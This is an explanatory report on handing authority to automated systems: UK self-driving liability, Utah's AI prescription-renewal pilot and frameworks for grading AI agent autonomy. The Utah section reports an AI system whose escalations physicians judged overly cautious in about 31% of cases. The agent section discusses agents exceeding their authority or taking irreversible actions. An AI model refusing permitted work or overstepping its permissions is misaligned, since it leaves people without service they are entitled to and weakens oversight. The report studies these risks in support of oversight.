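Suppose a car has a self-driving feature authorised for motorways in good weather. The owner drives to the motorway, switches the feature on and starts watching a film on the built-in screen. Heavy rain begins, and the car issues a "transition demand", a request that she take over within the authorised 10 seconds, but she doesn't respond.

| Point in the journey | Who controls the car | Who can be punished for the driving | Who compensates a victim | What the owner must do |
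|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to the motorway | The owner | The owner | The owner's insurer, if she is at fault | Everything a driver must do |
| Feature switched on | The car | The company, by regulatory penalties | The car's insurer, if the car caused the crash | Stay awake, fit to drive and in the driving seat |
| The 10 seconds after the request | The car | The company, by regulatory penalties | The car's insurer, if the car caused the crash | Prepare to drive, then take control |
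| After 10 seconds with no response | The car, which must deal safely with the situation | The owner, and the company if the car commits a traffic infraction | Probably still the car's insurer | Take control |

According to the Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the owner doesn't have to watch the road while the car drives, and the screen will switch off if the car issues a request. She still can't use a mobile phone or be over the alcohol limit. She also remains responsible for non-driving matters such as insurance, tolls and children's seat belts.

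Her immunity covers offences that arise from the way the car is driven, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The company doesn't take over her criminal liability for them, but if the car runs a red light, the government can fine the company, order it to prevent a repeat or make it compensate other road users. The kind of responsibility therefore changes, as well as who holds it. A human driver who kills somebody by driving dangerously may go to prison, whereas a company whose car drives the same way will usually face a financial or regulatory penalty.

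Under a 2018 law, if a car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims whether or not anyone is punished. The insurer can then try to recover the money from others at fault, such as the manufacturer. The owner may also be able to claim for her own injuries, which an ordinary policy wouldn't normally cover if she had caused the crash. The insurer could pay her less if she contributed to the crash, for instance by not installing a software update.

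During the transition period, the car must keep driving safely and legally. If the owner takes over after six seconds, she becomes the driver. Suppose she then hits a lorry that the car had been following too closely. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, she stays immune if the collision results from the car's earlier driving and her own driving has since met the standard of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances.

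If she does nothing, she loses her immunity after 10 seconds. The law then treats her as a driver who behaved as she did, in this case by ignoring a request to drive. She has a defence if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the missed request, for example if it stopped in the middle lane when it could have reached the hard shoulder. She needs only enough evidence to raise this defence, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

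But to claim immunity, she has to prove that the car was driving itself and that the 10 seconds hadn't run out, and she will probably need the car's records to do so. The Law Commissions, the official bodies whose review led to the Act, recommended recording every transition demand and keeping data needed for insurance claims for 39 months. The Department for Transport is considering the 39-month rule.

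### Cars with no user-in-charge

In a driverless taxi, the passengers have no driving duties and nobody on board can take over. The self-driving entity is still responsible for how the car drives, and a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey, such as a breakdown or a passenger who falls ill. One company may fill both roles.

If the self-driving entity and the operator are separate companies, the government can't fine the self-driving entity for a traffic infraction caused wholly by the operator's failure to meet its licensing duties. It can still fine the self-driving entity if that failure was only part of the cause. This should discourage the two companies from blaming each other while neither pays.

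Operators may use staff in a remote centre to help a car that is stuck. The Department for Transport expects these staff to identify objects or suggest a route, while the car keeps final responsibility for driving. Letting them steer and brake would be riskier, because their view of the road may be delayed or the connection may drop. The department asked for evidence on when to allow this and on how many cars one person should support at once.

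### Evidence and enforcement

A company will need two approvals from the Vehicle Certification Agency. Type approval confirms that the car meets technical standards. Authorisation then shows that the car can drive itself safely and legally, and shifts legal responsibility from the driver to the company. The company must also show that it is of good repute, has enough money to update its software and pay penalties, and is competent.

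The government hasn't decided exactly what evidence it will require for authorisation. For type approval, a draft United Nations regulation would require a safety management system, an evaluation of the company's test methods and a structured safety case, which sets out safety claims with the arguments and evidence for them. A software update could make an authorised car drive differently, so the department has asked when an update should require a new authorisation.

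Once cars are on the road, the government can demand documents, require employees to answer questions and, with a warrant, search a company's premises. It can withdraw an authorisation if the company breaks a requirement, the car commits a traffic infraction or the car no longer passes the self-driving test. It can also suspend the authorisation on suspicion while it investigates. If a faulty update has reached a whole fleet, people could die while the government waits for proof.

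The toughest penalties are for falsifying safety information or withholding it when it is required. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, rising to 14 if the information would have revealed an increased risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. A senior manager who consents to the original offence also commits it. Separate inspectors will investigate crashes without assigning blame, as aviation investigators do, which may make engineers more willing to explain what went wrong.

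### Careful and competent drivers

The Act requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer overall. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on ten draft principles, sets the standard at the level of such drivers. This is meant to be higher than the level of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The draft principles include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards, adapting to the weather and interacting safely with vulnerable road users.

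Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard was too low for machines that never get tired. Companies replied that nobody has defined or can measure a higher one. The department sided with the companies, partly to match the draft UN regulation and partly because delay would postpone any safety benefit.

It also declined to set a numerical target, because early fleets will be too small to show whether they have met it. Britain has about one road death for every 200 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than average. Fifteen cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would take about 800 years to cover that distance.

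The department will instead judge how the cars behave. Officials have adapted the framework that examiners use in human driving tests, and the department expects cars that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers. That is a bigger assumption for software than for people. People tend to fail in familiar ways, so an examiner who watches a learner handle one roundabout can infer a good deal about how they will handle the next. A neural network might handle both roundabouts and then fail to recognise a pedestrian in a carnival costume.

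Under the draft principles, comparisons with human drivers should use comparable places and sufficiently represent unimpaired, attentive British drivers. The consultation cites research by Waymo, an American robotaxi company, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles, but figures from American cities wouldn't meet those conditions by themselves.

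### The Tempe crash and the moral crumple zone

A crash in the United States shows what can happen when control passes to the car but accountability stays with the driver. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone.

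The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. A county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

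The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which blame falls on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

The Tempe crash fits this description only in part. Vasquez had a working brake and a duty to watch the road, so the conviction wasn't arbitrary. But Uber wasn't charged, even though it had designed a job in which one person had to stay alert for hours while the car did nearly all the driving, and had removed other protections.

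The Act would prevent this result for an authorised car, because the person in the seat would have no duty to watch the road. It wouldn't have helped Vasquez, because a test car that needs a safety driver fails the self-driving test, so the safety driver remains legally responsible.

### Whether people can take over in time

A smaller moral crumple zone may remain around the handover, where a person could be blamed for a crash they had little chance to prevent. The Act requires the transition period to be long enough for the person to prepare and take control, but it doesn't set a length. An existing UN regulation on automated lane keeping sets a minimum of 10 seconds, after which the car must start bringing itself to a safe stop. The newer draft UN regulation has no minimum and leaves manufacturers to justify the length they choose. The British safety principles don't cover handovers.

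In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. The slowest would have missed a 10-second deadline, though they might have hurried to meet one. Besides taking the wheel, a person who has been watching a film has to work out where the other cars are.

A longer period would help, but the car would need to foresee the problem sooner. At 70 miles per hour, it travels about 310 metres in 10 seconds and 630 metres in 20. It can easily predict the end of a motorway that far ahead, but not a lorry shedding its load. The car therefore has to handle sudden emergencies by itself, however long the period is.

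Poor takeovers could do more harm than missed ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that drivers miss 500 of 10,000 requests to take over. If the car's emergency stop goes wrong in 1% of those cases, there are 5 crashes. If drivers crash in 1% of the other 9,500 cases because they take over before they understand the traffic, there are 95 more. Regulators should therefore measure how well people drive after a handover as well as how quickly they respond.

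The law gives drivers a reason to use the whole handover period. A driver who takes the wheel after two seconds immediately becomes liable for their driving, while one who spends eight seconds looking around first is still immune during that time. After the handover, a driver's liability depends largely on how a court applies the words "in the circumstances". If the court expects someone who took control three seconds ago to react like someone who has been watching the road for an hour, it will blame drivers for a delay that the system's design made likely.

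### London in late 2026

The government expects the full system, including authorisation, to be in place in the second half of 2027, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The consultation on the safety principles closed on 9 September 2026. Parliament must approve a final version of the principles before the government can authorise any car.

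An interim permit scheme for passenger services has allowed trials with or without a safety driver since 15 May. The government grants the permits, but in London it needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no company had completed even the first stage of the process in London by early September. Kersley (2026) writes in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* that the government had promised driverless taxis by the spring.

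In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) called for Transport for London to control the permits itself. The committee was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's complex roads. It had also heard about cars that hesitated, made unexpected manoeuvres and dealt badly with emergency services.

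Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, using 12 cars licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that Transport for London later cleared up to 15 cars for the trials. Each car has a licensed driver, who must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible even while the software is driving. The driver's position is close to Vasquez's, and the Act's immunity doesn't apply.

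## Prescription renewals in Utah: authority granted in stages

In a Utah pilot, an AI system renews prescriptions under physician review. The state and the company, Doctronic, have agreed in advance to reduce that review in stages. Physicians first check every renewal before a pharmacy receives it, then every renewal afterwards, and finally only a sample.

The pilot began in January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved program in the United States to let AI legally take part in renewal decisions. Its main aim is to keep people with chronic conditions from running out of medicine. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of missed medication comes from difficulty getting a prescription, so faster renewals could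 solve only part of the problem.

### What the system may renew

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI system to renew a licensed provider's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title.

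The agreement lists 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as contraceptives and vitamins. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring.

A patient goes through five steps:

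1. The patient creates an account, confirms that they are in Utah and proves their identity. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes a selfie and photo ID.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the system checks that the name matches.
3. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed.
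4. A chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. The system either approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician licensed in Utah, which the agreement calls escalation.

The system must escalate a case if Surescripts shows a different dose, the information conflicts, the case falls outside clinical guidelines or the patient's answers suggest a complication. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can also escalate a renewal, which is labeled as coming from an AI system. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician.

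Much of this depends on the patient's answers. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a blood pressure drug in March, but not that the patient's kidneys have been failing since. A member of Utah's medical licensing board warned that patients may leave out medical history, intentionally or not, according to minutes published by the state.

### The laws Utah waived

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorise renewals. For this pilot, the state agreed not to enforce its licensing laws against Doctronic's system and to treat the system as meeting several telehealth rules if it follows the agreed steps. It also exempted the system from the requirement that telehealth providers keep medical records and make them available to patients.

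That exemption could make it harder for other doctors to follow a patient's treatment. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the original prescriber gets no alert when Doctronic renews a prescription. The company sends the renewal to Surescripts, where doctors can see it if they check.

Utah can't waive federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah and Doctronic argue that prescribing is part of medical practice, which the states regulate. Penn LDI, a health policy institute, considers the law unsettled, since a bill in Congress would explicitly let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval.

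### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces the physicians' role in three phases.

| Phase | Who or what it covers | Physician review | If the AI system wrongly approves a renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | A physician can stop it |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | The patient may already have the drug |
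| Three | All later renewals | 5–10% of renewals each month | A physician will probably never see it |

Some published accounts differ from the agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category and then a 10% sample, and the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives a similar account. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports 10% sampling in phase two. The agreement's figure is 250 patients in total across all drugs, and it requires physicians to review every decision in phase two.

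Requiring 250 reviews for each of the agreement's nine drug classes would have produced much more evidence, because physicians would have checked 2,250 renewals before any went out unreviewed. Only five of the 192 drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients requested every drug equally often, about seven of 250 requests would be for drugs in that class.

In phase two, the AI system's decision takes effect before a physician sees it, which makes this phase a bigger change than it looks. Phase three crosses what Engin calls the verification-to-delegation threshold, where only a sample of decisions is checked instead of all of them.

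The agreement also doesn't set a pass mark for moving between phases. It requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the AI system, but sets no minimum rate. In April, the state wrote that the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two, which leaves officials to decide what that means after they have seen the results.

### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the first five months of phase one. The table converts the percentages in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's article into counts per 1,000 requests. Fierce Healthcare reported that the actual sample was small.

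| Result | Percentage | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI system recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 91% of recommended renewals | 655 |
| First or second physician agreed | 97% of recommended renewals | 698 |
| Neither physician agreed | 3% of recommended renewals | 22 |
| AI system escalated the case | 28% of requests | 280 |
| Physician agreed with the escalation | 69% of escalations | 193 |
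| Physician found the escalation overly cautious | 31% of escalations | 87 |

When the first physician didn't agree to a renewal, it was because they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed only these disputed cases, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The 91% agreement rate from the first review is therefore a better guide than the 97% rate after the second.

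Most requests were suitable for renewal, which makes even 91% less impressive. If physicians would have renewed the prescriptions in the overly cautious escalations, they would have approved 742 of every 1,000 requests, so a program that approved everything would have agreed with them 74% of the time. Doctronic's system agreed with them about 85% of the time, counting both renewals and escalations.

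The results are also lower than Doctronic and the state claimed at launch, when they said the system matched doctors in more than 99% of cases. That figure appears to come from a company study of 500 urgent-care appointments, in which the system's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's 99.2% of the time and its top diagnosis matched 81% of the time. Because the study compared treatment plans for new complaints, the figure was never a good estimate of performance on renewals.

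The state welcomed the overcaution and wrote that it wasn't rushing to reduce it. Doctronic's other co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would help patients who now wait for a physician unnecessarily, but it could let through some cases that the system was right to escalate. The agreement doesn't restart the count of 250 patients after such a change, so evidence about the cautious version could be used to justify less supervision of a version that approves more.

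### Why agreement is not the same as patient safety

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. They had a professional duty to the patients, but they also worked with a company that needed good results to reach phase two. The state has since begun an independent review, but independence alone won't remove automation bias if the new reviewers can see the AI system's recommendations.

The reviewers also judged each renewal using the information that the AI system had gathered. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other. This suggests that the system's judgement is within the normal range for physicians who have the same information, but that information may lack an important fact. If a patient forgot to mention a recent stomach bleed, for example, the system and both physicians could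 all agree on a dangerous renewal.

Patients' later health would be a better test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page on the pilot's progress, stated after about three months that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. But the company has to report only the harm it knows about, and a patient who goes to hospital with internal bleeding may not think to tell Doctronic. The patient's usual doctor may not know that Doctronic renewed the prescription.

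In a stronger check, outside physicians would receive the full health records of a random sample of patients and decide whether to renew each prescription without seeing the AI system's answer. Months later, they would find out what had happened to each patient. The state could do the same for renewals in ordinary clinics, where covering doctors often approve requests with little individual review. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the AI system's error rate is an improvement over ordinary practice.

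The state has also received a report from an outside "red team", people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, which found potential vulnerabilities to such attacks. The state concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users, and that firm blocks prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. This is more reassuring about drug dealing than about patients who give the system false information without intending to attack it, such as someone who hides a side effect to avoid a doctor's appointment.

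### What 250 and 1,000 cases can show

Suppose physicians check 250 independent decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%.

| Decisions checked, with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 7 (requests for anti-clotting drugs, if patients request all drugs equally) | 35% |
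| 180 (renewals recommended in 250 requests) | 1.7% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even if phase one produced no errors, the true error rate could therefore be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, about 12 of the 1,000 patients in phase two would receive a wrong decision before a physician reviewed it, assuming one request each. An error-free phase two would lower that upper bound to 0.3%, or three errors per 1,000 decisions.

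These bounds depend on physicians recognising every error. If they caught only 34%, as in the CORA experiment, the bound after 250 decisions with no detected errors would be about 3.5%. The bounds also depend on cases being independent, but some patients renew several drugs, and one missed diagnosis could make all those renewals wrong.

Rare, severe harm is much harder to rule out. If one renewal in 10,000 caused a serious injury, the first 1,250 renewals would have about an 88% chance of including none, and Doctronic could complete both phases with a perfect record. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, physicians would have to check about 30,000 renewals and find no such injury.

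Phase three wouldn't reliably reveal the problem either. If the system processed another 100,000 renewals, about ten would cause serious injury. A 10% sample would have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing all ten. A 5% sample, which the agreement also allows, would have about a 60% chance. Even if the sample included one, the physician would have to recognise it, and the patient might already have been harmed.

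Sampling is better at detecting common faults than rare ones. If an update made the system wrongly approve 2% of renewals, 10,000 renewals would include 200 errors, and a 10% sample would contain about 20 of them. Phase three could monitor routine performance well, as long as something else protects patients from rare, severe errors.

### Extra rules for riskier drugs

The state's May memorandum proposed safeguards for some drugs. It recommended removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list of drugs the system could renew. Before each renewal of the anti-clotting drugs apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the system would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned operations. It would send the case to a physician if any answer was yes.

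Patients on these three drugs would also start with a 30-day supply, see a physician at about day 90 and have a physician's review twice a year. Doctronic would need current laboratory results on file. The memorandum proposed similar visits or tests for patients taking long-term prednisone or the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone. It would bar the system from renewing short courses of steroids by itself.

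These rules make more sense than relying on the same 250 patients for every drug, because they involve physicians where a mistake could do the most damage. But the rules still have gaps, such as not naming ticagrelor, another anti-clotting drug on the list.

The memorandum is less convincing about health records. Critics wanted the system to renew a drug only after seeing the patient's full record. The state preferred to have Doctronic recommend that patients share their record or book a free video appointment, and to let them decline both if they give a reason. It argued that the list already excludes the drugs for which records matter most. Yet the state also notes in the memorandum that kidney tests matter for metformin and liver tests for statins, and both are on the list. It also asks for laboratory results before the system renews anti-clotting drugs.

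The state's other argument is stronger. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. The memorandum acknowledges that a pharmacist talks to the patient in person and may know them, while the chatbot has neither advantage.

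In its slides for the board, the state lists its changes to the pilot, including better requirements on records, clearer procedures for certain drugs and the removal of one drug.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

A physician who signs a prescription can normally lose their licence for prescribing carelessly, and a patient can sue them for malpractice. In the pilot, a physician's name may appear on a renewal they never examined. The state agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber, if they don't deal directly with the patient. This protects them from becoming a moral crumple zone, as the safety driver in Tempe did. The protection doesn't seem to cover a physician who reviews a case badly.

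The agreement leaves Doctronic open to ordinary legal claims. The company is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system, and must cover any claims against the state offices involved. The state can end the agreement at any time, which would remove the company's legal protection.

According to Fortune, Doctronic says its malpractice insurance covers the AI system and holds it to the same legal standards as a doctor. But an insurer normally pays only what the company legally owes, so the policy doesn't determine whether the company is liable. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello says it is unclear whether a company in this position has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Courts have had few such cases to decide.

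Doctronic's terms of service made this worse by stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limiting damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Since a renewal costs about $4, the limit would nearly always be $200. If a wrong renewal led to a $100,000 hospital bill and a court upheld the terms, the company would owe $200 and the insurer would have almost nothing to pay.

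In May, the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for claims about renewals. Its slides for the board later listed updated terms among the changes to the pilot. The state should have caught the problem earlier, since the terms were public and the pilot had been running for four months. In Britain, people harmed by a self-driving car have a clearer route to compensation, through the car's insurer.

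### The licensing board's call for suspension

In a letter on 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The signatories wrote that they had heard about the agreement only after the system was live, and that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient. A patient who keeps renewing without a proper assessment might stay on an outdated treatment for years.

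The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. It invited the board to examine the results and help assess future proposals, but noted that the board's role is advisory.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but not to the board's main concern. Physician review makes phase one safer, but the pilot is meant to reduce that review. The American College of Physicians acknowledged that physicians were checking renewals in the current phase, but objected to any plan for AI to approve renewals without a physician's review at the time of approval.

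Each side could be right about different patients. Someone who has taken the same allergy tablet for ten years probably gains little from a physician's review, while someone on a blood thinner may gain a lot. The agreement moves both drugs into phase two at the same time. A separate schedule for each class of drug, as some early reports described, would address more of the board's objection.

Relations have since improved. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI policy office, told Fierce Healthcare that the office had set up a joint working group with the board.

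### Newer pilots

Seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in phase one. Its 12-month agreement took effect when it was signed in October 2025, more than two months before the system went live, and allowed one extension of up to a year. The state deserves credit for accepting this delay rather than reducing supervision to keep the pilot on schedule.

The wider program has grown faster. Utah had already approved a second company, Legion, and in October 2026 it added three more pilots, which cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The systems could eventually provide medication and care plans without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026).

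The acne pilot gives AI more authority than Doctronic's because it covers initial prescriptions, not just renewals. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the service, which comes from Nolla Health and has three stages of physician review. When Doctronic's system renews a drug, a clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the treatment. Nolla's system has no such earlier decision to rely on, so a good record on renewals would be weak evidence that it can prescribe safely.

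Mello had warned of this kind of expansion in the *JAMA Health Forum* commentary *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published in March, two months before the first results. No journal seems to have published an analysis of those results since. The new pilots do have outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

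The state had about 40 further proposals to assess when it presented its slides to the board. One of its ideas for permanent rules is a licence modelled on medical training, in which an AI system would pass a federal evaluation and then complete a monitored "digital residency". Staged authority works for young doctors partly because each one treats a limited number of patients and changes little from week to week. A company can change an AI system overnight for every patient who uses it, so a licence would have to specify which changes send the system back to an earlier stage.

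## AI agents: what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do

Doctronic's system makes one kind of decision, whether to renew a prescription or send the case to a physician, but an AI agent may take hundreds of different actions on a single instruction. If a developer asks a coding agent to fix a slow web page, the agent might read 150 files, edit 12 of them, run the tests 30 times and then try to restructure a database. Reading a file is almost harmless, but a mistake in the database could destroy a company's records. A single trust requirement for the whole task would be too strict for reading files or too lax for restructuring the database.

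Small error rates also add up over a long task. Under the model of expected harm, an error rate of 0.1% was acceptable for a program that decides without review. An agent that makes independent mistakes at that rate has an 18% chance of making at least one in 200 actions. Most of these mistakes would do little damage, since a broken edit will often fail a test and the agent can correct it. The danger comes from mistakes in the few actions that nobody can reverse.

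### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent's autonomy by what its user has to do. In the paper's main example, an agent researches the economic effects of generative AI and finds articles it can't open.

| Level | User's role | How they divide the work | What happens when an article is locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request | The user deals with it |
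| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The agent tells the user, who decides whether to get the article |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for the user's preferences and expertise | The agent asks the user for login details |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only about obstacles and consequential actions | The agent asks for login details, and otherwise skips the article |
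| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off | The agent keeps trying or changes its approach |

Autonomy here means the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user, a meaning close to process autonomy. Feng and colleagues treat it as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability and from its "agency", which depends on its tools. A program that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has a lot of autonomy and little agency.

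The levels are a less reliable guide to risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money by itself after one simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs no approval. Moving an agent from level 5 to level 4 therefore makes it safer only if the user would refuse its harmful requests.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, should certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent stays at or below that level. The outside body would also run its own tests. A certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and surroundings, so a developer who added a tool for changing databases would have to renew it. Other agents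 could read the certificate before working with the agent.

The proposed test doesn't quite suit a safety certificate, which has to show that an agent stops when it should. The test measures how much help the agent needs. Evaluators would first run the agent with no user and rate it at level 5 if it completed its tasks well enough. If it didn't, they would add approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeded. An agent that never asks permission and often fails could get a low rating, because it succeeds only with a lot of help.

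Evaluators would also need to test the agent in situations where it could finish a task by exceeding its authority. To rule out a violation rate above one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 trials without a violation, and they might have to repeat much of this testing whenever the developer changed the model.

### Capability and permission

*Separating Capability from Permission*, a July 2026 framework by ExxonMobil staff, gives each agent two ratings. The capability rating runs from C1, for a model that recognises patterns, to C5, for a system that could run a whole operation. The second rating is the level of autonomy that the company allows:

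- A1: a person calls on the agent for one small task at a time.
- A2: the agent advises, and people carry out every action.
- A3: the agent acts under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to undo it or another way to limit the damage.
- A4: people set goals and limits but don't approve individual actions.
- A5: people set policies, and the agent makes operational decisions within them.

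Capability limits what an agent can be allowed to do, so a C4 agent can be allowed A4 at most. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable at that level and lower the level until it is. If the risk is too high even at A1, the organisation has to redesign the agent before using it. An agent also shouldn't operate above the level of accountability the organisation is prepared to accept.

ExxonMobil has applied the framework to two systems. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It has a capability of C4, although its individual agents reach only C3. The company allows it A3, because a badly chosen repair could corrupt data that other systems use. The second answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells, using sources such as the roughly 20,000 field reports that engineers review each year. It has a capability of C3, but the company allows it only A2, partly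 because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down a well.

At A2, ExxonMobil relies on engineers to catch the second system's bad recommendations. Yet it chose A2 partly because nobody can check the system's outputs against an independent record, so engineers may be no better at catching its errors than physicians were at catching CORA's. The low level keeps accountability clear, but it doesn't by itself show that the recommendations are safe to use.

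The cap on accountability has a similar limitation. It should stop a company from using an agent whose failures it would refuse to answer for. But a company willing to accept blame could still give a dangerous agent a high level, even though outsiders might suffer most of the harm. Only the separate question about risk guards against this, and the framework lets each organisation choose how to answer it.

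### Whether anyone can undo an action

Approving a payment doesn't make it any easier to recover. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, therefore separate who authorises an action from whether anyone can undo it. They combine the five user roles with five levels of agency:

1. The agent works only with material the user supplies.
2. It uses safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
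3. It reads outside sources but can't change them.
4. It makes changes that are cheap to reverse, such as saving a draft.
5. It makes changes that are costly to reverse, such as payments and entries in official records.

Safin and Balta argue that the less people check an agent, the less power it should have to cause lasting damage. They describe several ways to adjust how much people check an agent or how much lasting damage it can do. A "checkpoint" is a pause for human review at a fixed step, whatever the agent has produced. With "escalation", the agent decides when to stop and ask. "Tool fencing" builds limits into a tool so that it rejects forbidden requests, whatever the model tries. "Write staging" holds a change in a draft area, where people can discard it until someone confirms it.

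In one of Safin and Balta's examples, a public body uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. The designers considered having an expert approve every email. As the sorting became more accurate, they dropped this checkpoint and sent only low-confidence cases to an expert. Safin and Balta rate the emails as reversible, since the recipients can correct a mistake. This is doubtful if a document contains someone's medical details, because the wrong department will already have read them.

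In the model of expected harm, reversibility reduces the loss from each error. Suppose a wrongly deleted database costs a company 1,000,000 without a backup and 20,000 with one. A backup that always works reduces the expected harm by 98%, as much as a reviewer who catches 98% of wrong deletions. If the backup fails 5% of the time, the average loss is 69,000, and the backup reduces the harm as much as a reviewer who catches 93%. That is still better than any reviewer did in the experiments on human checking.

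### One coding agent, four actions

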